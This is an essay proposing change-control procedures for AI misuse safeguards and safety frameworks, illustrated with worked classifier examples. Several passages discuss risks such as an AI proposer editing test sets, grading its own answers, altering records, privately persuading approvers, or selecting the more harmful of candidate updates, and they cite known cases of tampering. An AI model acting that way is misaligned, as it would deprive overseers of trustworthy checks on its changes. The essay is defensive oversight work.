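The next table compares current practice with the usual steps of change control. "Absent" means that the published rules cover the subject but do not include the step. "Undisclosed" means that a developer may carry out the step internally, but outsiders cannot confirm it. The entries rely mainly on information from Anthropic, which publishes the most detail.

| Step | Change to the safety framework | Change to a safeguard in operation |
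|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Present: the current published version | Partial: Risk Reports describe the safeguards, but the first one overlooked the contractor platforms |
| Proposal | Present at Anthropic, which names the proposers | Undisclosed |
| Screening | Not needed at Anthropic, where every amendment goes to the board | Undisclosed: the developer decides which changes are noteworthy |
| Evaluation | Absent: the company gives reasons but has no fixed criteria for an acceptable amendment | Undisclosed, apart from the general aim of not significantly increasing risk |
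| Independent review | Absent: the board consults the Trust, but no outside reviewer has to see the amendment first | Partial: outsiders review some reports and have begun to work on site |
| Approval | Present, but entirely within the company | Partial: senior staff approve major deployments, while authority over smaller changes is undisclosed |
| Verification | Partial: a third party checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures | Partial: the missing filters went unnoticed for 11 months |
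| Record | Present: a changelog and past versions | Partial: later Risk Reports cover noteworthy changes |

The two kinds of gap need different remedies. A developer could fix an undisclosed step by publishing its internal procedure, or by letting an embedded assessor confirm that staff follow it. Some secrecy is reasonable, since revealing exactly how a company retuned its bioweapon classifier could help someone evade it. The company has much less reason to keep secret who approved the change or what kind of test it had to pass.

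Where a change-control step is missing, a new rule is needed to add it. For framework amendments, the most serious omission is probably a written evaluation against fixed criteria, because the other steps depend on it. Anthropic's board could approve the May 2025 footnote, and the company could record it accurately in the changelog, without anyone having to state whether the company met the requirement it was about to remove.

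## A change-control procedure for AI safeguards

An AI developer could fill many of the gaps in its current practice with seven steps that older industries already use, from recording a baseline to auditing the results.

### Which parts are already published

The idea of the baseline comes from safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until the system is retired. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using them for advanced AI systems, and *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) then worked one out in detail.

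*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published match to the later steps. It covers AI systems that help to improve themselves, and recommends limits on what a system may change, tests before an update takes effect, separate authority to propose and to approve updates, and records that let engineers undo an update along with anything built on it. These are principles, without thresholds or forms to fill in.

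Nobody appears to have published a version of the nuclear rule, 50.59, for AI safeguards. The screening question, criteria and approval levels below are new adaptations of that rule and others, and no company has tested them as a set. The numbers in the examples are invented.

| Step | What the developer does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Records each safeguard, the threat it addresses and the test that supports it | Published AI safety cases |
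| Screening | Asks whether a change could weaken a safeguard or its test | Adapted from 50.59 |
| Evaluation | Measures the change against fixed criteria, one at a time | Adapted from 50.59 and the FDA's advance plans |
| Review | Has someone outside the proposer's team run separate checks | Published AI proposals |
| Approval | Sends riskier changes to more senior people | Published as a principle, with levels adapted from other industries |
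| Staged release | Starts with a small share of users and sets limits for reversal | Ordinary software practice |
| Audit | Checks what is running against what someone approved | Adapted from nuclear inspection, with the continued attack testing in Clymer and colleagues |

### Recording the baseline

The baseline should let a newcomer find out what each safeguard is, whom it should stop and why anyone thinks it works. Clymer and colleagues provide a good model because they define the threat so specifically. Their hypothetical developer wants to stop novices who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who would spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. A red team, people paid to get past the safeguards, tries to obtain answers to a representative set of harmful requests. The developer measures how long this takes and estimates whether the effort would deter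 novices. If the estimated risk is above a set threshold, the developer does not release the system.

A baseline entry for a misuse classifier might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Safeguard | Classifier version 7, with its exact settings |
| Where it runs | A named list of every product and internal platform |
| Threat | Novices who want help making a biological weapon |
| Test | 1,000 attacks from a red team that did not build the classifier |
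| Result | 980 attacks stopped and 20 missed |
| Cost to users | 1% of harmless requests wrongly blocked |
| Models covered | The two models used in the test |
| What relies on it | The account monitor, which samples few conversations because the classifier stops most attacks |

The list of platforms would have given someone at Anthropic a reason to check the contractor sites where its filters were missing. The list of models matters because the few attacks that get through can do more harm when the model is more capable. Putting a new model behind an unchanged classifier counts as a change, and someone has to repeat the test.

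### Screening each change

During screening, an engineer asks whether the change could make a safeguard less effective, remove it from anywhere it now applies, or make its failure harder to notice. If the engineer cannot rule this out, the change gets a full evaluation. Retraining a classifier, switching off a filter for a test, and sampling fewer conversations all require a full evaluation, but correcting a spelling mistake in an error message does not.

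The procedure also covers changes to record-keeping. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends that developers who change a system's logging retest whether the logs capture the evidence they need. This is sensible because a gap in the logs can hide a failure anywhere else in the system.

A developer also has to define what triggers a review. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) discusses one framework under which safety cases and mitigations "may be updated if deemed necessary" after monitoring, and calls for more detail on what would make an update necessary.

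Software can do some of the screening. The developer can list the files, settings and data that each safeguard depends on, and the software can flag any change to them. This will miss some changes that affect a safeguard indirectly, such as one that leaves a classifier too little time to finish, so engineers should also be able to flag changes by hand.

To avoid a gap in its records like the one at San Onofre, an AI developer should record a name and a one-sentence reason for each change it screens out. This would take little extra work, because its software already logs every change to the code.

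### Evaluating a change against fixed criteria

| | The change needs senior approval if it would: | Where the line falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | let more test attacks through | Misses rise more than 10% above the current version's, or more than 25% above the original baseline's |
| 2 | make the safeguard easier to defeat | A red team needs clearly less time |
| 3 | leave a gap in coverage | Any product, model or group of users loses the safeguard |
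| 4 | weaken one safeguard on the assumption that another will make up for it | Any such assumption |
| 5 | make a new kind of harm possible | The baseline does not analyse it, and it is about as likely as the harms that the baseline covers |
| 6 | make failures harder to notice | Any loss or delay of monitoring or records |
| 7 | exceed or move a limit in the safety framework | Any amount |
| 8 | replace the test, the way of grading it or the pass mark | The same safeguard gets a better result than before |

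The 10% threshold comes from the nuclear test for accident frequency, and the 25% is a placeholder. A developer would have to choose its own figures, preferably when no proposal is pending. As in the nuclear rule, a gain on one criterion can't offset a loss on another.

Criterion 4 is needed because two teams can each weaken their own safeguard while relying on the other's. Suppose the classifier misses 2% of attacks and the account monitor misses 10% of those, so 0.2% get past both. The classifier team lets its miss rate double to 4% because the monitor will catch most of what gets through. The monitor team then lets its miss rate double to 20% because the classifier stops nearly everything. Now 0.8% of attacks get past both, four times the original share, although each team thought its own change was minor. Gong and colleagues also warn that updates that are safe separately may not be safe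 together.

### Replacing a misuse classifier

Suppose an engineer proposes to replace version 7 of the classifier with version 8. The new version stops 96% of the test attacks instead of 98%, but wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless requests instead of 1%. If the company receives 10 million harmless requests a day, it would wrongly block 60,000 fewer of them. The engineer describes this as a large gain for users in return for a two-point drop in the percentage of attacks stopped.

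Those figures are correct, but the number of attacks that get through has doubled, from 20 in 1,000 to 40. This increase is far above the 10% limit, and the gain for users cannot offset it. The company may still adopt version 8, but the engineer's own team cannot approve it. The engineer has to take the trade-off to someone more senior, who will be accountable for both the extra missed attacks and the improvement for users.

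The reviewer should first ask whether the trade-off is necessary. A classifier of this kind typically gives each request a score and blocks those above a threshold. If engineers lowered version 8's threshold until it stopped 98% of attacks again, it might wrongly block 0.7% of harmless requests. Users would get half the benefit with no increase in missed attacks. The reviewer would still need to check that the 20 attacks it now missed were no more dangerous than the 20 missed before.

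The size of the test matters too. With 1,000 attacks, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time if the two versions were equally good. With 200 attacks, the same rates would give four misses for one version and eight for the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If a test is too small to settle the question, the developer should treat the change as a weakening until a larger test shows otherwise.

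Now suppose the team adopts a new set of test attacks at the same time. The reviewer asks for all four combinations:

| Attacks stopped | Old test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| Version 7 | 98% | 99% |
| Version 8 | 96% | 98% |

Without this table, the team could report that the classifier stopped 98% of attacks before the change, on the old test set, and 98% after it, on the new one. Both figures would be true, but they match only because the new set is easier. On either set, the classifier misses twice as many attacks after the change.

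The new test set is therefore a separate change, which meets criterion 8 because version 7 does better on it. The developer may have good reasons to adopt it, for example if many of the old attacks no longer work on any model, but should decide that separately and keep the old set for comparison. Gong and colleagues recommend the same kind of check, in which evaluators rescore saved versions of a system with both the old and new tests.

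### Ten small changes

Suppose instead that ten changes each raise misses by exactly 10%, so none crosses the first line in criterion 1.

| Changes made | Attacks missed | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | 1.00 times |
| 1 | 2.20% | 1.10 times |
| 2 | 2.42% | 1.21 times |
| 3 | 2.66% | 1.33 times |
| 5 | 3.22% | 1.61 times |
| 10 | 5.19% | 2.59 times |

After ten changes, the classifier misses about 2.6 times as many attacks as it did before them, a higher miss rate than version 8's. Under the 25% limit on total drift, the third change would go to senior approvers.

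Comparing each version only with the previous one would probably not even detect the individual steps. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 2.2% at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 80,000 attacks for each version. Comparing the latest version with the original baseline would need only about 530 for each version to detect the total rise, from 2% to 5.19%.

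AI developers have an advantage over nuclear plant owners because they can store the original classifier and run it again. If attackers develop new methods, developers can try them on the old and new versions on the same day. They can then tell whether a worse result comes from a weaker safeguard or a harder test.

The developer also has to update the original baseline when a safeguard improves. If a later classifier misses only 1% of attacks, the developer should make that the new baseline once the classifier has run reliably for a few months. Otherwise its miss rate could more than double before it crossed the total limit. Only the most senior approvers should be able to set a weaker baseline.

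### Independent review and approval

The reviewer should work outside the proposer's team, have no responsibility for the product's launch date, and produce at least one result that the proposer did not supply. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two are less likely to share blind spots. It also gives the red team extra advantages, because a real attacker might put in much more effort than the red team does.

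The level of approval depends on what the safeguard prevents and on whether the change meets a criterion.

| Harm the safeguard prevents | Change meets no criterion | Change meets a criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Limited and reversible, such as spam | A colleague | Independent reviewer and head of safety |
| Serious, such as large-scale fraud | Independent reviewer | Independent reviewer and a senior executive outside the product team |
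| Catastrophic, such as a biological attack | Independent reviewer and head of safety | A board committee, after written advice from an outside reviewer |

Version 8 would go to the board committee. Gong and colleagues argue for stronger controls on changes to tests and to anything many systems share. The company could therefore treat a change to a shared test as one row more serious than it otherwise would.

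Even the top level here is inside the company, whereas a nuclear plant owner has to ask the NRC. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually get approval in advance. A regulator could phase in oversight of major safeguard changes in the same order. It would need enough technical staff to answer in days, since a company may change its classifiers far more often than it begins a large training run.

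### Staged release and audit

A staged release can quickly show whether a new version helps users, but it takes much longer to show whether the version also helps attackers. Suppose the company first gives version 8 to 1% of its users, who send about 100,000 requests a day. Version 8 will wrongly block 600 fewer of these requests each day, so the improvement will be obvious by the first evening. If one request in a million is a serious attack, this group will produce an average of one attack every ten days. Version 8 misses two more attacks in every 100 than version 7 does, so the company would wait an average of 500 days for the first extra miss.

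The company should therefore run version 7 alongside version 8 during the first stage and have people examine the requests that the two versions handle differently. The red team should attack version 8 throughout. The company should decide in advance which results would make it restore version 7.

After release, an auditor should confirm that the running version matches the approved one and covers every platform in the baseline, and should recalculate the total drift. Testing has to continue, because even an unchanged safeguard can get weaker if attackers learn more. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the red team keeps working after release, and the developer must fix a growing risk within a set time. Clymer and colleagues use one month, but call this an arbitrary stand-in.

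Outside auditors may not be able to publish what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so that other developers would not see confidential information. METR still had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence. Every audit agreement should give the auditor at least that right.

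### How many changes AI systems write

The procedure has to cope with a large and growing number of changes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's AI, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code it merged as of May 2026, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter as in 2024. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the company's filing for its share offering, reports that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions in September and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The two multiples may not measure quite the same thing.

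Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate productivity, but reviewers still have to read the extra lines. If an engineer spent half an hour a day reviewing code in 2024, reading 45 times as much at the same speed would take more than 22 hours a day. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as fast as Claude writes it.

Claude is also doing more of the research. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026. *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* (杨), a Chinese report, adds that the share had been below 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude does most of the work while people give general instructions and supervise. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

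The company had about 30,000 AI agents working at the same time. In August, its monitors blocked roughly one in 47,000 of the agents' more than a billion decisions, or more than 20,000 in total. Reviewing every blocked decision would mean looking at nearly 700 a day.

Most of these changes have nothing to do with safeguards. Screening matters because a company that evaluated all of them would have little time for the few that could do serious harm.

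### Approving routine updates in advance

Many changes that affect safeguards are routine. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues adds newly found attacks to its training data and updates its models every 24 hours. No board committee could review each update, and a slow review would leave known weaknesses open. The developer could instead approve a limited type of update in advance, as the FDA does for medical software.

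A plan for the classifier might have these terms:

- Engineers, or an AI system, may retrain the classifier on newly found attacks, but may not change its design or the requests it covers.
- Each update must miss no more than 220 of 10,000 test attacks, and wrongly block no more than 1.2% of harmless requests.
- If an update fails, the previous version stays in use. After two failures in a month, updates stop until someone has investigated.
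- Every month, the red team adds attacks that the developers have not seen and compares the latest version with the original.
- The plan ends after six months, or earlier if the company puts a new model behind the classifier.

The larger test makes a lucky pass less likely. A classifier that really missed 2.4% of attacks would pass a test of 10,000 attacks only about one time in ten, but it would pass a test of 1,000 that allowed 22 misses about 40% of the time. Even a one-in-ten chance is too high if the company can try again every day, because at least one of 30 independent attempts would almost certainly pass by luck. The procedure limits the number of failed attempts to prevent this.

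### AI systems as advocates and reviewers

An AI system may write the proposal, the evidence and the code for a change to a safeguard. Four rules would keep this manageable while still letting the AI system help.

The proposal should identify which parts an AI wrote, which model was used, and who instructed it. The persuasion experiments suggest that this disclosure will not make readers much harder to persuade. It mainly helps the company choose a reviewer that does not depend on the same model, and find related changes later if that model turns out to have a fault. The proposal should also record how many alternatives the AI tried. Gong and colleagues give the example of two candidate updates with harmful-action rates of 10% and 30%. A process that always selects the second has a rate 10 percentage points above the candidates' average. A reviewer who sees only the selected update cannot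 detect this, so the company should keep the rejected versions.

Neither the AI nor the person using it should argue for the change privately with an approver. Questions and answers belong in the file. An approver can easily break this rule without meaning to, by asking for a summary of the proposal from an AI assistant that runs on the model that wrote it. The approver then gets the advocate's account in private. The approver should read the main claims directly or use an unrelated model.

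The checks that decide whether a change is approved should not depend on the model that proposed it. That model should not be able to edit the test set, grade its own answers or change the records. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* recommends that an AI be allowed to propose a safeguard but not be the only one to approve it. Final approval, control of permissions and the power to restore an earlier version should stay outside what the AI can modify. This recommendation is an inference from known cases of tampering, and the paper notes that developers still need to test whether it works.

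Finally, a named person should be accountable for each approval and able to explain, without an AI's help, why the change is acceptable. The company should limit how many approvals one person can give in a week, because someone who signs 300 in a day is unlikely to have reviewed each one carefully.

AI reviewers are still valuable. Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change to its code. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs that got past the checks in use at the time and caused incidents on the claude.ai website. The rest would still have reached users.

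Adding a second AI reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults, both will miss only 4% when their mistakes are unrelated, but still 20% when they miss the same faults. Gong and colleagues warn that using a different verifier does not ensure independence. A company can measure the overlap by planting known faults in sample proposals and recording which reviewers find each one. It should include human reviewers in the same test.

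### Whether AI risks can be measured well enough

Nuclear engineers have decades of data on how often pumps fail, but AI developers have nothing similar for catastrophic misuse. Google DeepMind acknowledges that, although red-teaming can show how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, more research is needed to relate this to overall risk. Clymer and colleagues produce a risk estimate, but it depends partly on surveys of expert judgement.

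This objection is weaker against comparing two versions of a safeguard than against estimating total risk. The company can see that version 8 misses twice as many test attacks as version 7 without knowing how often anyone will attempt a biological attack. Most judgements under the nuclear rule are qualitative too.

But the comparison is only as reliable as the test. If many of the thousand test attacks are versions of the same trick, they provide much less information than a thousand distinct attacks would. The procedure also can't show that missing 2% was acceptable in the first place. The company has to justify that in its safety framework.

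### Delays and emergencies

A slow review causes harm. If the company takes ten days to decide on version 8, it will wrongly block 600,000 requests that version 8 would have answered, including some from doctors and scientists. Nuclear plant owners had a similar complaint about the old version of 50.59.

Each level of approval should have a deadline. If reviewers miss it, the proposal should go to the next level up rather than take effect by default. Otherwise, an advocate could get a change approved just by submitting more than the reviewers can read.

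Changes that strengthen a safeguard need a faster route. If a new attack is spreading, two authorised engineers should be able to tighten the classifier or restrict access to the model immediately, and they should complete the paperwork within two working days. They should still try the change on a small group for a few minutes first, since CrowdStrike's faulty update was also meant to improve security.

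An emergency measure should expire after perhaps 14 days unless someone reviews and renews it. If the threat has passed, staff should be able to return to the earlier baseline without a full evaluation, because engineers might hesitate to tighten a safeguard if the change would be hard to undo. If the threat remains, removing the measure would weaken protection, so it needs the usual approval.

### Who can change the procedure

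A company that writes its own procedure can also change it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how clearly AI developers describe changes to their safety frameworks. Zhu counted 392 material changes in eight revisions that came with some explanation. For 64% of these changes, readers could not tell from the developer's account that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. For 30%, the account did not mention the type of commitment at all. Across all 12 revisions studied, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them.

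Google DeepMind, for instance, changed its threshold for AI that accelerates research. The old version gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example, while the new one refers only to "historical rates". In its announcement, the company described its capability levels as "sharpened".

Zhu does not infer that companies meant to hide anything. The exact percentages are uncertain, because Zhu was the only human coder, and AI models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks. But Zhu's proposed remedy does not depend on them. Developers would list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy also helps. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its policy, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while its written summaries left two unclear. Anthropic did not publish a marked-up copy for the much larger rewrite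 that produced version 3.0.

The procedure should therefore also govern changes to itself. Each amendment should list every change, require approval at the highest level, and take effect only after a notice period of perhaps 30 days. The amendment should not apply to proposals already under review or models already in testing. These rules would prevent a company from relaxing a requirement eight days before a launch that depended on the change.

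Someone outside management also needs the power to refuse changes. Gong and colleagues argue that an authority must approve any change to the update process, and that the change must not be able to replace that authority. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is one candidate. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its trustees have no financial interest in the company and can generally elect and remove the directors who will form a majority of the board. Requiring the Trust to consent to policy amendments, rather than only be consulted on them, would be a stronger check, but the company could presumably remove that requirement later unless a law or an outside contract prevented it.
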